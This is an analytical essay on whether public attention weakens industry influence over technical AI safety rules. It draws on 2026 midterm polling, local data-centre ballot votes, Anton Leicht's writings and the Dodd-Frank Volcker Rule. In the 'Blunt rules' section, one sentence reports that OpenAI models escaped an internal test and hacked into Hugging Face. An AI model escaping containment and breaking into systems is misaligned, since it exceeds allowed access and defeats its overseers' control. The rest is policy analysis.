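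Culpepper's view of disagreements between companies is less encouraging for those who want strict rules. He accepts that they can challenge expert committees' bias towards business, but calls this "low-voltage conflict" that quiet institutions routinely settle. A committee that compromises between two developers may still produce a rule that both accept and that nobody outside the industry would have chosen.

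Rival companies can also agree on detailed rules that would apply to them all, even while they disagree about whether a law should exist. Every developer gains from protection for its trade secrets, freedom to design its own tests, and limits on penalties before any harm has occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow the state's power to act against developers before a catastrophe and to drop a proposed new regulator. The legislators largely met both requests in August. OpenAI still opposed the bill, but it would have benefited from the same changes. The leading developers also work together on testing methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Disagreement between companies is therefore better evidence of a limit on industry when it concerns a particular clause than when it concerns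 a whole bill.

Business can lose in EU lawmaking even when companies are not divided. *When and why does business lose* covers the positions of 1,043 non-state actors on 112 controversial issues in EU proposals from 2008 to 2010. Outcomes tended to move towards the positions of citizen groups and away from those of business, even when the analysis accounted for conflict among companies. Business was often defending existing policy against a Commission that wanted to change it and had the support of citizen groups and the European Parliament. The pattern was stronger where there was more conflict and where Parliament had more power. These findings count against the idea that industry usually gets its way in EU law, but controversial clauses in a legislative proposal are not strictly quiet politics, and the data would not include a test method that nobody disputes in public.

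### Safety researchers as insiders

Industry's opponents can also work quietly, as Danish union leaders already do. AI safety researchers often have the technical knowledge and government contacts that bring influence in quiet politics. Much of the philanthropic money supporting them has funded research, fellowships and expert advice, and far less has funded mass campaigns.

The best-known evidence comes from Politico, which reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies working on AI. Politico also reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, played a key role in preparing President Biden's executive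 order on AI. That order was the basis for the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, so safety experts may have helped shape one of the most technical rules of the period. But the leading developers were also advising the White House, and without the early drafts, outsiders cannot tell whose advice produced the rule's compute threshold.

In Europe, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, pressed for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. It also publishes Uuk's newsletter on the Act's enforcement. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave the institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code of practice.

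Critics object to this influence for different reasons. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Some researchers who study discrimination and surveillance argue that wealthy donors have drawn officials' attention away from harms that AI already causes. Horizon has said it acts independently of its funders. Campaigners such as PauseAI, who want to halt development of more powerful models, prefer to mobilise the public.

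The donations are large for a field of non-profits, but industry has far more lobbyists in Washington. The two sides also overlap. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the company's first large funding round. A shared investor doesn't prove that a group acts for a company, but it makes the group harder to regard as an independent check. Access may also depend on holding views that business can accept, as with Denmark's union leaders. A researcher who wants better tests will probably get a committee seat more easily than one who wants to stop the models from being built.

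Influence gained this way can also disappear quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Few voters had heard of its reporting rule, so dropping it carried little political risk.

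## The view that public attention makes technical rules worse

Some supporters of AI safety regulation think more public attention would backfire. They accept that it can weaken any influence companies gain over the rules when few people are watching, but they expect the resulting rules to be cruder, more partisan, and possibly worse for safety.

### Leicht's case for settling precise rules early

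Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest version of this view in *Seductive Salience*. He predicts that as voters care more about AI, policy will follow the public's general mood, whereas many advocates expect it to follow what voters think about AI. He argues that AI affects people through long chains of causes that are hard to trace, so people will blame it for things it did not do. Once AI job losses become a major issue, for example, voters will connect any rise in unemployment with AI, whatever caused it. Support for an AI law would then depend more on prices and jobs than on what the models can do.

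Politicians also tend to attach a new issue to the message they already have. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up AI safety, with help from safety advocates, as part of a much older campaign against corporate power. Leicht thinks the policy the two politicians proposed is unsound and has almost no chance of passing, though he admits that bringing them the subject sounds like a success for the advocates. He says even sympathisers now defend the policy only as a way to "send a message".

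He does not want to keep all AI policy quiet, because large-scale redistribution in response to job losses would never pass without public pressure, and noisy coalitions are good at blocking things. Opponents of a federal moratorium on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear human extinction. They only had to agree to oppose it, and they have found it much harder to agree on what Congress should do instead.

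Leicht would keep rules away from public attention only when they need precision and the second-best version could do more harm than good. He thinks international treaties and safety rules for the most capable models may belong in this group. He argues that advocates and companies should settle such rules before the public takes an interest, and could even coordinate their political spending to keep politicians on other subjects for a while. If attention is unavoidable, he thinks they should have workable policies ready for politicians to take up.

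People who distrust public attention say that it falls on the wrong subject, produces blunt rules, makes AI a partisan issue, and leads businesses to spend more. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Attention to the wrong subject

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 survey respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, did worst in every demographic group. This supports Leicht's description of the public, but the paper recommends the opposite strategy. It argues that everyday concerns can create "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks more broadly. A message test can't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't measure how legislators respond to public concern.

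The subject of public attention matters because different worries call for different laws. In ChinaTalk's interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht considers what would happen if unemployment reached 10%. Voters would mainly want to stop AI from replacing workers, so governments would restrict its use in the economy. Companies could comply and still build more powerful models for their own use, which is what people worried about losing control of AI most want to prevent.

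The best evidence for this claim would be laws whose safety provisions shrank or disappeared as public attention grew. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are weaker evidence because, although they concerned construction rather than the testing of models, a local limit on building doesn't prevent Congress from also passing a safety law.

### Blunt rules

Leicht worries that rushed safety rules would heavily restrict the models that companies release and leave their private models unrestricted. Voters might see such rules as strict, even though unreleased models can also be dangerous. Thieves can steal them, and the OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test. The rules could increase the danger if they persuaded companies to keep their strongest models private for longer.

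Mass movements also find it hard to change their demands. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues that a movement built around a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations would already have an unworkable demand, because developers have changed how they make models more capable. Specialists can drop an outdated number, but a movement's supporters may see the change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because road deaths show what remains to be done, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. However, rules made quietly can also go out of date. The EU still uses the 10²⁵ threshold, although no mass movement defends it.

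Alarm among insiders can also produce a badly fitted rule without much public pressure, as in Leicht's best recent example. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual hacking abilities, the US government and the developers began working out a framework for early official access to new models. Leicht thinks the framework is designed too narrowly around hacking. Early access lets defenders fix software before a model's release, but nobody could stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that a biological model might help design. By his account, banks alarmed about hacking had contacted the Treasury, and senior officials then overreacted because the government had built so little expertise beforehand.

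*Artificial Debates*, a blog post on the political science of AI, also warns of blunt rules, predicting that a politician who says "ban it" will beat one who offers careful regulation. But it attributes this partly to the habit of addressing only decision-makers, which left nobody making a public case for AI, and recommends starting a public debate before a backlash arrives.

A fair test would be to have specialists compare drafts of the same rule from before and after it attracted attention and judge which would work better. Even a clear loss of precision might be worth accepting. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist, that companies don't follow them because nobody makes them, and that a serious national regime would probably remove most of the risk. If so, waiting for a precise rule could do more harm than adopting a rough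 one.

### Partisan conflict

Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021) argues that the US Congress passes many bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention. Passing a well-known bill helps the president, so members of the other party have a reason to block it. They lose nothing by supporting a bill that few voters have heard of, such as the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The article cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that the parties move further apart on an issue when a president champions it. But journalists prefer to cover fights, so some bills may get little coverage because the parties already agree on them. Stronger evidence would come from a bill that became better known while its contents stayed the same.

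*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those invited, and on studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI policy had broad support in both parties. That support narrowed as AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, as lobbying became better coordinated, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. The move to stronger measures could divide the parties even without public attention. The paper also suggests that subjects the public follows may be more prone to partisan conflict but less open to capture, so both supporters and critics of salience could be right about its effects.

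Politicians are more divided over AI than voters are. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that nearly 70% of Republicans in Congress were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Among voters, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Lee's argument may explain the split in Congress better than public opinion does, since Democrats have a reason to oppose an industry they associate with President Trump.

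### Business spending

Companies may pay for political campaigns when they can no longer rely on going unnoticed. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. Groups that favour light regulation, funded largely by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, spent $27.9 million. Groups that campaign for AI safety or against the power of AI companies spent the other $44.4 million. Attention seems to have drawn money to both sides, and the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. But companies have funded both sides, so the totals don't show how much the industry spent compared with its opponents.

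To show that attention caused the spending, a researcher would need to compare what companies spent on a rule before and after the public noticed it, preferably alongside a similar rule that stayed obscure. That comparison would not show whether the money changed the rule. Heavy spending can be a sign that ordinary lobbying has stopped working, though the German banks' campaign on capital requirements shows that companies can also win by campaigning publicly.

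### The case for widening a conflict

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the classic argument for seeking attention. He observed that the result of a conflict depends heavily on who takes part, because anyone who joins changes the balance. The stronger side can therefore secure the result in advance by keeping the conflict small, while the losers have a reason to appeal to public authority. In a closed meeting about a test protocol, a developer's engineers may know far more than anyone else, and a safety group that is losing the argument risks little by going to a newspaper.

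Schattschneider did not promise that newcomers would help the side that invited them. Opponents of public housing also widened conflicts, by demanding local referendums on building projects. He warned that the main danger to any cause is a bigger and often irrelevant conflict that takes over the public's attention and loyalty. If a group publicises a dispute about incident reports, the argument could turn into one about jobs or President Trump, much as Leicht predicts. Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and said that such a view could not be proved, so his address doesn't show how often advocates gain by widening a conflict.

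The democratic reply to Leicht starts from the premise that officials have little electoral reason to follow voters' wishes on a rule if they think voters will never hear of it. General support for regulation may not be enough to make them act. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, reported two months before the midterms that overwhelming majorities in both parties wanted tougher AI rules, yet Democratic leaders had done little except on data centres.

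Settling rules quietly also leaves the decision to people who already have access. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI safety community worked in private for years, leaving a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the publication that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the law. Extinction ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so in Transformer's view safety advocates may need to ally with other causes to be heard at all.

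Leicht answers the democratic objection by arguing that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first, and that voters can judge their record at the next presidential election. This argument works better for statutes than for technical rules, because voters can hardly judge, for example, a testing agreement that the government has not published.

He also agrees that public opinion helped defeat the proposed moratorium in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove it. But he objects to deliberately building a movement, because politicians treat spontaneous anger as a sign of wider public feeling and may dismiss protests that wealthy funders appear to have organised.

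The two sides disagree most sharply about whether companies will compromise. Leicht rejects the comparison with small charities fighting the tobacco industry, since today's safety groups have money and contacts in Washington. He expects companies to accept moderate rules now because they fear harsher ones once the public is angry. themayadecline (2026) disagrees, arguing in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk will also reduce profits, so no leading developer will be an ally. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises the campaign group Guardrails Alliance. Quiet negotiators may also depend on the campaigners Leicht discourages, because companies will fear public anger only if somebody seems able to arouse it.

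### Less industry influence and better rules

Culpepper found that business loses influence as salience rises. He did not show that the public gets better rules as a result, so both sides of the debate over whether public attention makes rules worse can accept his finding.

If an AI system caused a widely reported power cut, voters might demand that developers report every malfunction within a day, and companies might be unable to block the rule. Industry would have less influence over it than over a narrower rule, but the AI Office's small enforcement team could overlook a serious warning among thousands of trivial reports. If companies and officials had instead decided which malfunctions to report without public attention, they might have left out near misses, and the office would never have received the warning.

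Which of these failures is worse depends on the rule. Leicht's argument is strongest where a slightly wrong requirement changes companies' behaviour in a dangerous way, as when it leads them to keep powerful models out of sight. It is weaker where a rough rule still does some good, such as a duty to keep records that inspectors can examine later. Voters can also soften the choice by demanding a duty and leaving specialists to define it. The definition would then get little public attention compared with the statute, and on Culpepper's account companies would regain much of their influence when it was written.

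Congress may soon provide a test of Leicht's view. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he predicted a short opportunity for legislation after the 2026 midterms, followed by chaos once the presidential primaries begin. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the Democrats' large gains, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. If Congress does pass a safety law, Leicht's view implies that its technical provisions will get worse as the primaries approach and more voters pay attention, while his critics would expect the weakest provisions to be those that received the least public attention.

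## How much the public attends to AI safety rules

The quiet politics thesis fits AI safety rules only if few voters follow them. American polls and local votes from 2026 suggest that AI as a whole has become more salient but still ranks far below the cost of living, and they give little reason to think that many voters have noticed any particular safety rule. At the midterm elections in November, people in dozens of towns voted against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In one exit poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Another pollster found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. These results can all be true because the questions measured different things.

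### Why measures of salience disagree

The survey questions closest to Culpepper's definition of salience make people choose between issues. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. The question didn't suggest any issues, so the answers reflect only what was already on voters' minds. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer that at least 4% of voters gave. The economy came first with 29%, and about half of those voters mentioned the cost of living. Foreign policy and President Trump made the list with 4% each, but AI did not.

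Many polls offer a list of issues instead, so the result depends on which issues the pollster includes. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) gave likely voters eight issues to choose from in February, but AI was not one of them, so the poll could not measure how many considered it the most important. In NBC's October poll, 3% of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to the magazine Reason.

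Issues score higher when polls let people name more than one concern. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a September survey that asked Americans to name priorities for the president and Congress. Sixteen percent named AI, up from 7% the previous December, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living and 38% named health care.

Other polls ask people to rate each issue separately. Respondents don't have to weigh AI against rent, so many issues can get high ratings at once. The wording of the scale also affects the ratings. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew in October that the economy was "very important" to their vote. That same month, Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, reported that 50% called it "extremely important". Most of the gap probably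 comes from the stricter label rather than less interest in the economy. The order of issues varies less than the percentages. In Khatib's results, health care ties with the economy, and the war with Iran ranks third. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, describes the same three issues leading Gallup's October ratings.

Culpepper's own measure, the amount of news coverage, can differ from all of these. National reporters covered the local votes on data centres, for example, although very few Americans could vote in them. A count of articles also depends on the search term. A search for "artificial intelligence" would find stories about share prices, new products and cheating at school, so a high count would not be evidence that anyone was reading about regulation.

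### The November 2026 midterms

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local contests about data centres. The side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

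In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 46 wins in 47 contests for the same side. Both counts include 13 failed proposals in favour of data centres, so the extra contests in Lundry's count are all attempts to restrict them. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes voter-approval requirements that local people wrote to stop a data centre, which may explain some of the difference.

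National surveys found similar opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities did not want a data centre in their community. Lundry puts the figure from that exit poll at 76% overall and 62% among Republicans.

These results show which side voters took, but not how much they cared. Someone who came to vote for a senator could also mark a box about data centres in a few seconds. In Wilmington, Ohio, the residents who collected enough signatures to force a vote on four rezoning decisions clearly cared a great deal. About 80% of voters then chose to overturn the decisions, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Some of them may have given the issue little thought before seeing the ballot. The local contests drew only about 260,000 votes in total, a tiny fraction of the national electorate.

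Surveys about voting for Congress come closer to measuring salience. The table orders them by result, along with the September survey on priorities.

| Question, in short | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal) | 1% for AI | Mills |
| What was the most important issue in your vote? (TrueDot) | 3% for data centres | Lundry |
| What should the president and Congress prioritise? (Navigator, several answers) | 16% for AI | Boudreau |
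| How important was this to your vote? (AP Voter Poll, "crucial" only) | About 25% for AI data centres | Lundry |
| How important was this to your vote? (NBC exit poll, "crucial" or "major") | 56% for AI and data centres | Lundry |

The last two rows differ less than they appear to. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial, almost the same share as chose the top rating in the AP Voter Poll, and another 33% called them a major factor. The AP survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so chance is unlikely to have changed its figure much. AI did not lead in either poll. In NBC's, 90% called government corruption crucial or a major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

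An experiment by TrueDot shows how much a rating question can inflate an issue's apparent importance. Lundry describes the survey of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for and TrueDot ran in late October. TrueDot randomly split the sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, only 33% said data centres had influenced them. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but because the split was random, the 24-point gap almost certainly comes from the wording. NBC's 56% probably also includes people who would have said data centres made no difference if NBC had asked that first.

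The same voter could contribute to all of these results. Suppose a woman in Ohio votes for a Democrat mainly because groceries have become expensive. She also votes to ban a data centre planned near her home. When an exit pollster asks whether data centres were a factor, she calls them a major one, since she has just voted on the subject. When another pollster asks what drove her vote, she says prices. Cygnal's 1% therefore means that AI was hardly ever the main reason for a vote, not that only 1% of voters care about AI. Of these results, Cygnal's matters most for salience in Culpepper's sense.

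### What the opposition to data centres was about

The woman in Ohio might also object to the data centre because she expects it to raise her electricity bill. In TrueDot's survey, higher bills were the most common worry about data centres, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI at 15%. Higher bills also ranked first in the survey that Boudreau reports, followed by the use of scarce water. Polls that allow only one answer will count her under the cost of living and so understate how much data centres matter to her, but her vote isn't evidence of concern about AI safety either.

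People who favour AI development may not support a data centre near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% of MAGA supporters would back a data centre within ten miles of their home.

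The two subjects overlap somewhat, though. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the event Mills covered that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said that people in focus groups described them as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". The local data centre may have been the only part of the AI industry that such people could vote against. The ballot results are therefore some evidence of unease about AI as a whole, but the surveys don't show how much of the opposition came from that unease.

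Commentators also dispute whether this was a "data center election". Lundry thinks it was about affordability, and that data centres were the part voters could see. *Reason* argues that 3% is a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger over data centres added to anger over prices. On either reading, few people were voting about how companies should test their models.

Quiet politics depends on whether politicians think voters will notice, so politicians' expectations matter as much as the polls. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in April that 6% of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. By August, Lundry reports, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck",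 referring to the Ohio senator Jon Husted, who went on to lose. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

These Democrats may have won for other reasons. *Reason* notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, though it suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Still, politicians in both parties changed their positions within months. Public opinion shifted just as fast. The share of Americans opposed to a data centre in their community rose from 32% in December to 58% in September. So a subject that congressional staff considered minor in April could determine how candidates campaigned in the autumn.

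### Wanting regulation and giving it priority

Large majorities of Americans support tougher AI rules in principle, as Winsor reported before the midterms, but that support does not show how much the issue matters to them. In Cygnal's poll, AI came last among the things that drove respondents' votes, yet they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. In a university poll in Ohio, cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But when TrueDot asked voters nationally what Washington should prioritise in 2027, 10% chose data centres, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs.

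Survey respondents can support a regulation without giving up action on anything else, but a legislator who spends six months on an AI bill has to neglect other work. Some of the support may also be very weak, since people will answer questions about things they have never considered. In an experiment that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of respondents offered an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. A poll that found 70% support for a particular testing rule could therefore be poor evidence of how many people had heard of the rule.

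Voters who want AI regulation also have trouble rewarding politicians for it. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share among the twelve subjects listed. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. The parties might compete to become the one voters trust on AI, but until one succeeds, a politician who works hard on an AI safety bill has little reason to expect votes in return.

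### From AI to a particular rule

None of the questions above concerns a compute threshold, a technical standard or the definition of an incident, but they do set a rough upper limit on how many people consider such rules their top priority. Fewer than 4% of registered voters named AI in answer to Pew's open question, and that group would include people thinking about jobs, children or fake videos as well as anyone who wanted to hear about a specific AI safety rule. The share who consider a clause on incident reporting the most important subject in politics must therefore be close to zero. A larger number may know about a rule without ranking it first.

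The ballot measures provide some indirect evidence, because a few dealt with procedure. Lundry groups the contests by type and gives the average vote share for restricting data centres.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
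| Temporary bans | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that never mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

A requirement for a hearing or an independent review is more like an AI safety rule than a ban is, because it determines how officials will reach a decision. Support for such requirements was much lower. Lundry explains this by saying that voters reject a data centre they can picture but divide closely over a procedure. Five contests in different towns can't establish this, however, and only about 430 people voted in Harwood. Some voters may have understood the procedures and opposed them because they dislike planning rules in general.

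The bans that apply only above a certain size are a closer parallel to the AI Act's compute threshold. They show that a few specialists can choose a rule's threshold even after a loud public campaign. Most of these bans set the limit at 25 megawatts of power, including those in the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury. People there voted on a technical threshold, but they could only accept or reject the whole ban. The people who drafted the measure decided that the limit would be 25 megawatts rather than, say, 15 or 50.

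Researchers could measure a rule's salience directly by asking people which AI rules they had heard of, with an invented rule included to show how many were guessing. They could also count the articles that discuss a particular clause, separating general newspapers from the trade press, and ask legislators' staff whether they expected any voter to notice a change in the clause. Without such evidence, the claim that technical AI safety rules have low salience is an inference. It is a strong one, because to follow a rule a voter has to pay attention to AI, then to its safety and not only its effects on electricity bills or jobs, then to a particular law, and finally to a detail in that law.

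The inference is less secure for Europe, where the AI Act and its code of practice contain some of the most detailed rules. The polls cited here are all American, so they don't show how Europeans rank AI against other issues. The negotiations over the AI Act do fit the same pattern, since facial recognition received far more public attention than incident reporting.

A test of the quiet politics thesis has to use the salience of the particular rule, which can be very low even when AI as a whole is salient. Public worry about AI might still affect a rule that nobody is watching. Officials who quietly removed near misses from the definition of an incident would have to consider how that would look after an accident, when reporters might go back through the drafts. That risk gives officials some reason for caution, and it should grow as people worry more about AI. But it depends on whether somebody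 has kept the drafts and can explain to the public what the change did.

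## What financial regulation shows about attention and influence

Financial regulation is the best-studied comparison for AI safety rules. Bank rules are highly technical, and banks know their own business better than officials do. Public attention rose suddenly in the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks while many people lost their jobs and homes. If Culpepper is right, banks should have lost influence after the crisis and regained it as voters' attention faded. Some evidence fits this pattern. But people were seldom angry about the details of the rules, and in two cases banks themselves publicised a technical rule, which was then weakened.

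### The Volcker Rule before the first draft

The main American response to the 2008 financial crisis was the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010. One section, the Volcker Rule, restricts proprietary trading, in which banks trade for their own profit, and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. The idea is simple, but it is hard to apply because the law lets banks keep bonds to sell to customers, and those look the same as bonds a bank bought because it expected their price to rise. Congress left federal agencies to define the difference, and their wording could decide whether a profitable business remained legal.

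Kimberly Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) studied the nearly fifteen months between the signing of the Dodd-Frank Act and the agencies' first draft of the rule in October 2011. Agencies do much of their work before they publish a draft, partly because courts may reject a final rule that departs too far from it. Researchers can rarely see who talks to officials this early, but after Dodd-Frank, five federal bodies began publishing logs of their meetings about the Act.

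A new council of financial regulators also asked the public how the agencies should implement the Volcker Rule, and received about 8,000 letters. Most proposed rules attract only a handful of comments, so this one was unusually salient for a technical rule. But 7,316 of the letters, or 91%, were copies or slight variations of a form letter from three campaign groups. Another 515 came from people who wrote their own. These averaged 86 words, and one was just the word "regulate". The writers called bankers "hogs" and "criminals" and wanted strict enforcement, but they offered almost no suggestions about what should count as proprietary trading. Industry letters typically cited statutes, court cases and data. The longest letter, from a trade association for securities firms, ran to 19,500 words.

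The table shows who met the agencies about the rule during those months.

| Participants | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, asset managers, insurers and other financial companies | 351 | 78% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 8% |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7% |
| Campaign groups, unions and research groups | 19 | 4% |
| The rule's two Senate sponsors, former central banker Paul Volcker, and their staff | 12 | 3% |

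JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings, almost as many as everyone in the last two rows combined. The figures count each organisation at a meeting separately, so they overstate the number of actual meetings for both sides. Campaign groups and unions nearly always attended together, and all of their meetings with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took place on a single day. The chief executive of Goldman Sachs, by contrast, met the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with no other company present.

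The financial industry was also more united than Krawiec had expected from news reports and the debate in Congress. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed strict limits on the desks, but they asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in hedge funds. Large institutional investors stood to gain if banks stopped trading against their own customers, but they hardly took part, and their association sent a supportive letter of fewer than 300 words.

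These figures measure participation, and Krawiec leaves open how much influence the participants had. Some of the evidence suggests that the industry's influence was limited. The rule's two Senate sponsors and Volcker kept meeting regulators after most voters had stopped following the subject. Krawiec also cites research by Susan Webb Yackee, which found that interest groups have less influence over a final rule when Congress pays it more attention. A few senators who understand a definition may therefore do more to protect it than thousands of people who sign a form letter.

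### From the draft to the final rule

The agencies took another round of comments after they published the draft, and many letters again followed a template. Fortune (2012) reprinted one in which the writer described the crisis's effect on their family and asked for automatic penalties for banks that broke the rule. Banks also asked their customers to write. Demos, a think tank that supported the rule, summarised a Bloomberg report that some banks had recommended consultants and law firms to help clients argue that the definition of proprietary trading was too broad.

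In one case, public anger led people to work on the details of a financial rule. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* reported that Occupy the SEC, a working group of the protest movement Occupy Wall Street, included lawyers and former finance professionals. Members told Truthout that people with industry experience made up a slight majority of the group. They chose to focus on the "nitty-gritty" of the Volcker Rule and sent the agencies a 325-page letter on its loopholes. Few of them would have read the draft if the crisis had not made banks a political subject. A noisy movement can therefore help with a technical rule by recruiting a few people who already have the expertise, even if most of its supporters never learn what the rule says.

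A scandal then drew attention to the draft rule's exemption for hedges, which are trades meant to protect against other losses. In May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed large losses, which eventually exceeded $6 billion, on trades it had described as hedges. The draft rule would have let banks hedge the risks of a whole portfolio, and critics said this exemption could cover almost any bet. The final rule of December 2013 required banks to tie each hedge to specific, identifiable risks. JPMorgan's losses probably helped bring about this change, because they gave reporters and senators a simple example of what the exemption might allow.

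Later changes loosened the Volcker Rule. Congress exempted most small banks in 2018, and in 2019 the agencies stopped presuming that any position a bank held for less than 60 days was a proprietary trade. Few voters were following the subject by then, so the loosening fits Culpepper's thesis. But President Trump had appointed regulators who wanted lighter rules, and they might have made the same changes even if more voters had been watching.

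### Whose comments regulators use

Most Dodd-Frank rules drew far less public attention than the Volcker Rule. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2013) reported that, nearly three years after Obama signed the Act, agencies had written only 38% of the 398 rules they needed, and that industry lobbyists often made their case with no consumer or reform group there to oppose them. The delay may also have helped the industry by pushing the remaining decisions further from the crisis.

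In *Presence and Influence in Lobbying* (2019), Pamela Ban and Hye Young You identified more than 2,900 organisations that lobbied on Dodd-Frank in Congress, at the SEC, or both, and checked which ones the SEC cited when it explained its final rules. The SEC was much more likely to cite organisations that had met with it or had hired its former employees. It also cited trade associations and members of Congress more often than other commenters. Citations are better evidence than a count of letters that officials noticed an argument, but agencies also cite comments to reject them. Organisations with good arguments may also be more likely to get meetings in the first place.

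Daniel Carpenter, who had argued for a demanding standard of proof for capture, later worked with Devin Judge-Lord, Brian Libgober and others on *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, which linked comments on Dodd-Frank rules to the wealth of the organisations that sent them. Wealthier organisations took part more often, and final rules were more likely to change in the direction they had requested. This appears to be partly because they can pay for more sophisticated legal and technical comments. The study comes closer to measuring influence because it compares what organisations requested with how the text changed, though a wealthy company might ask mainly for changes it expects to get.

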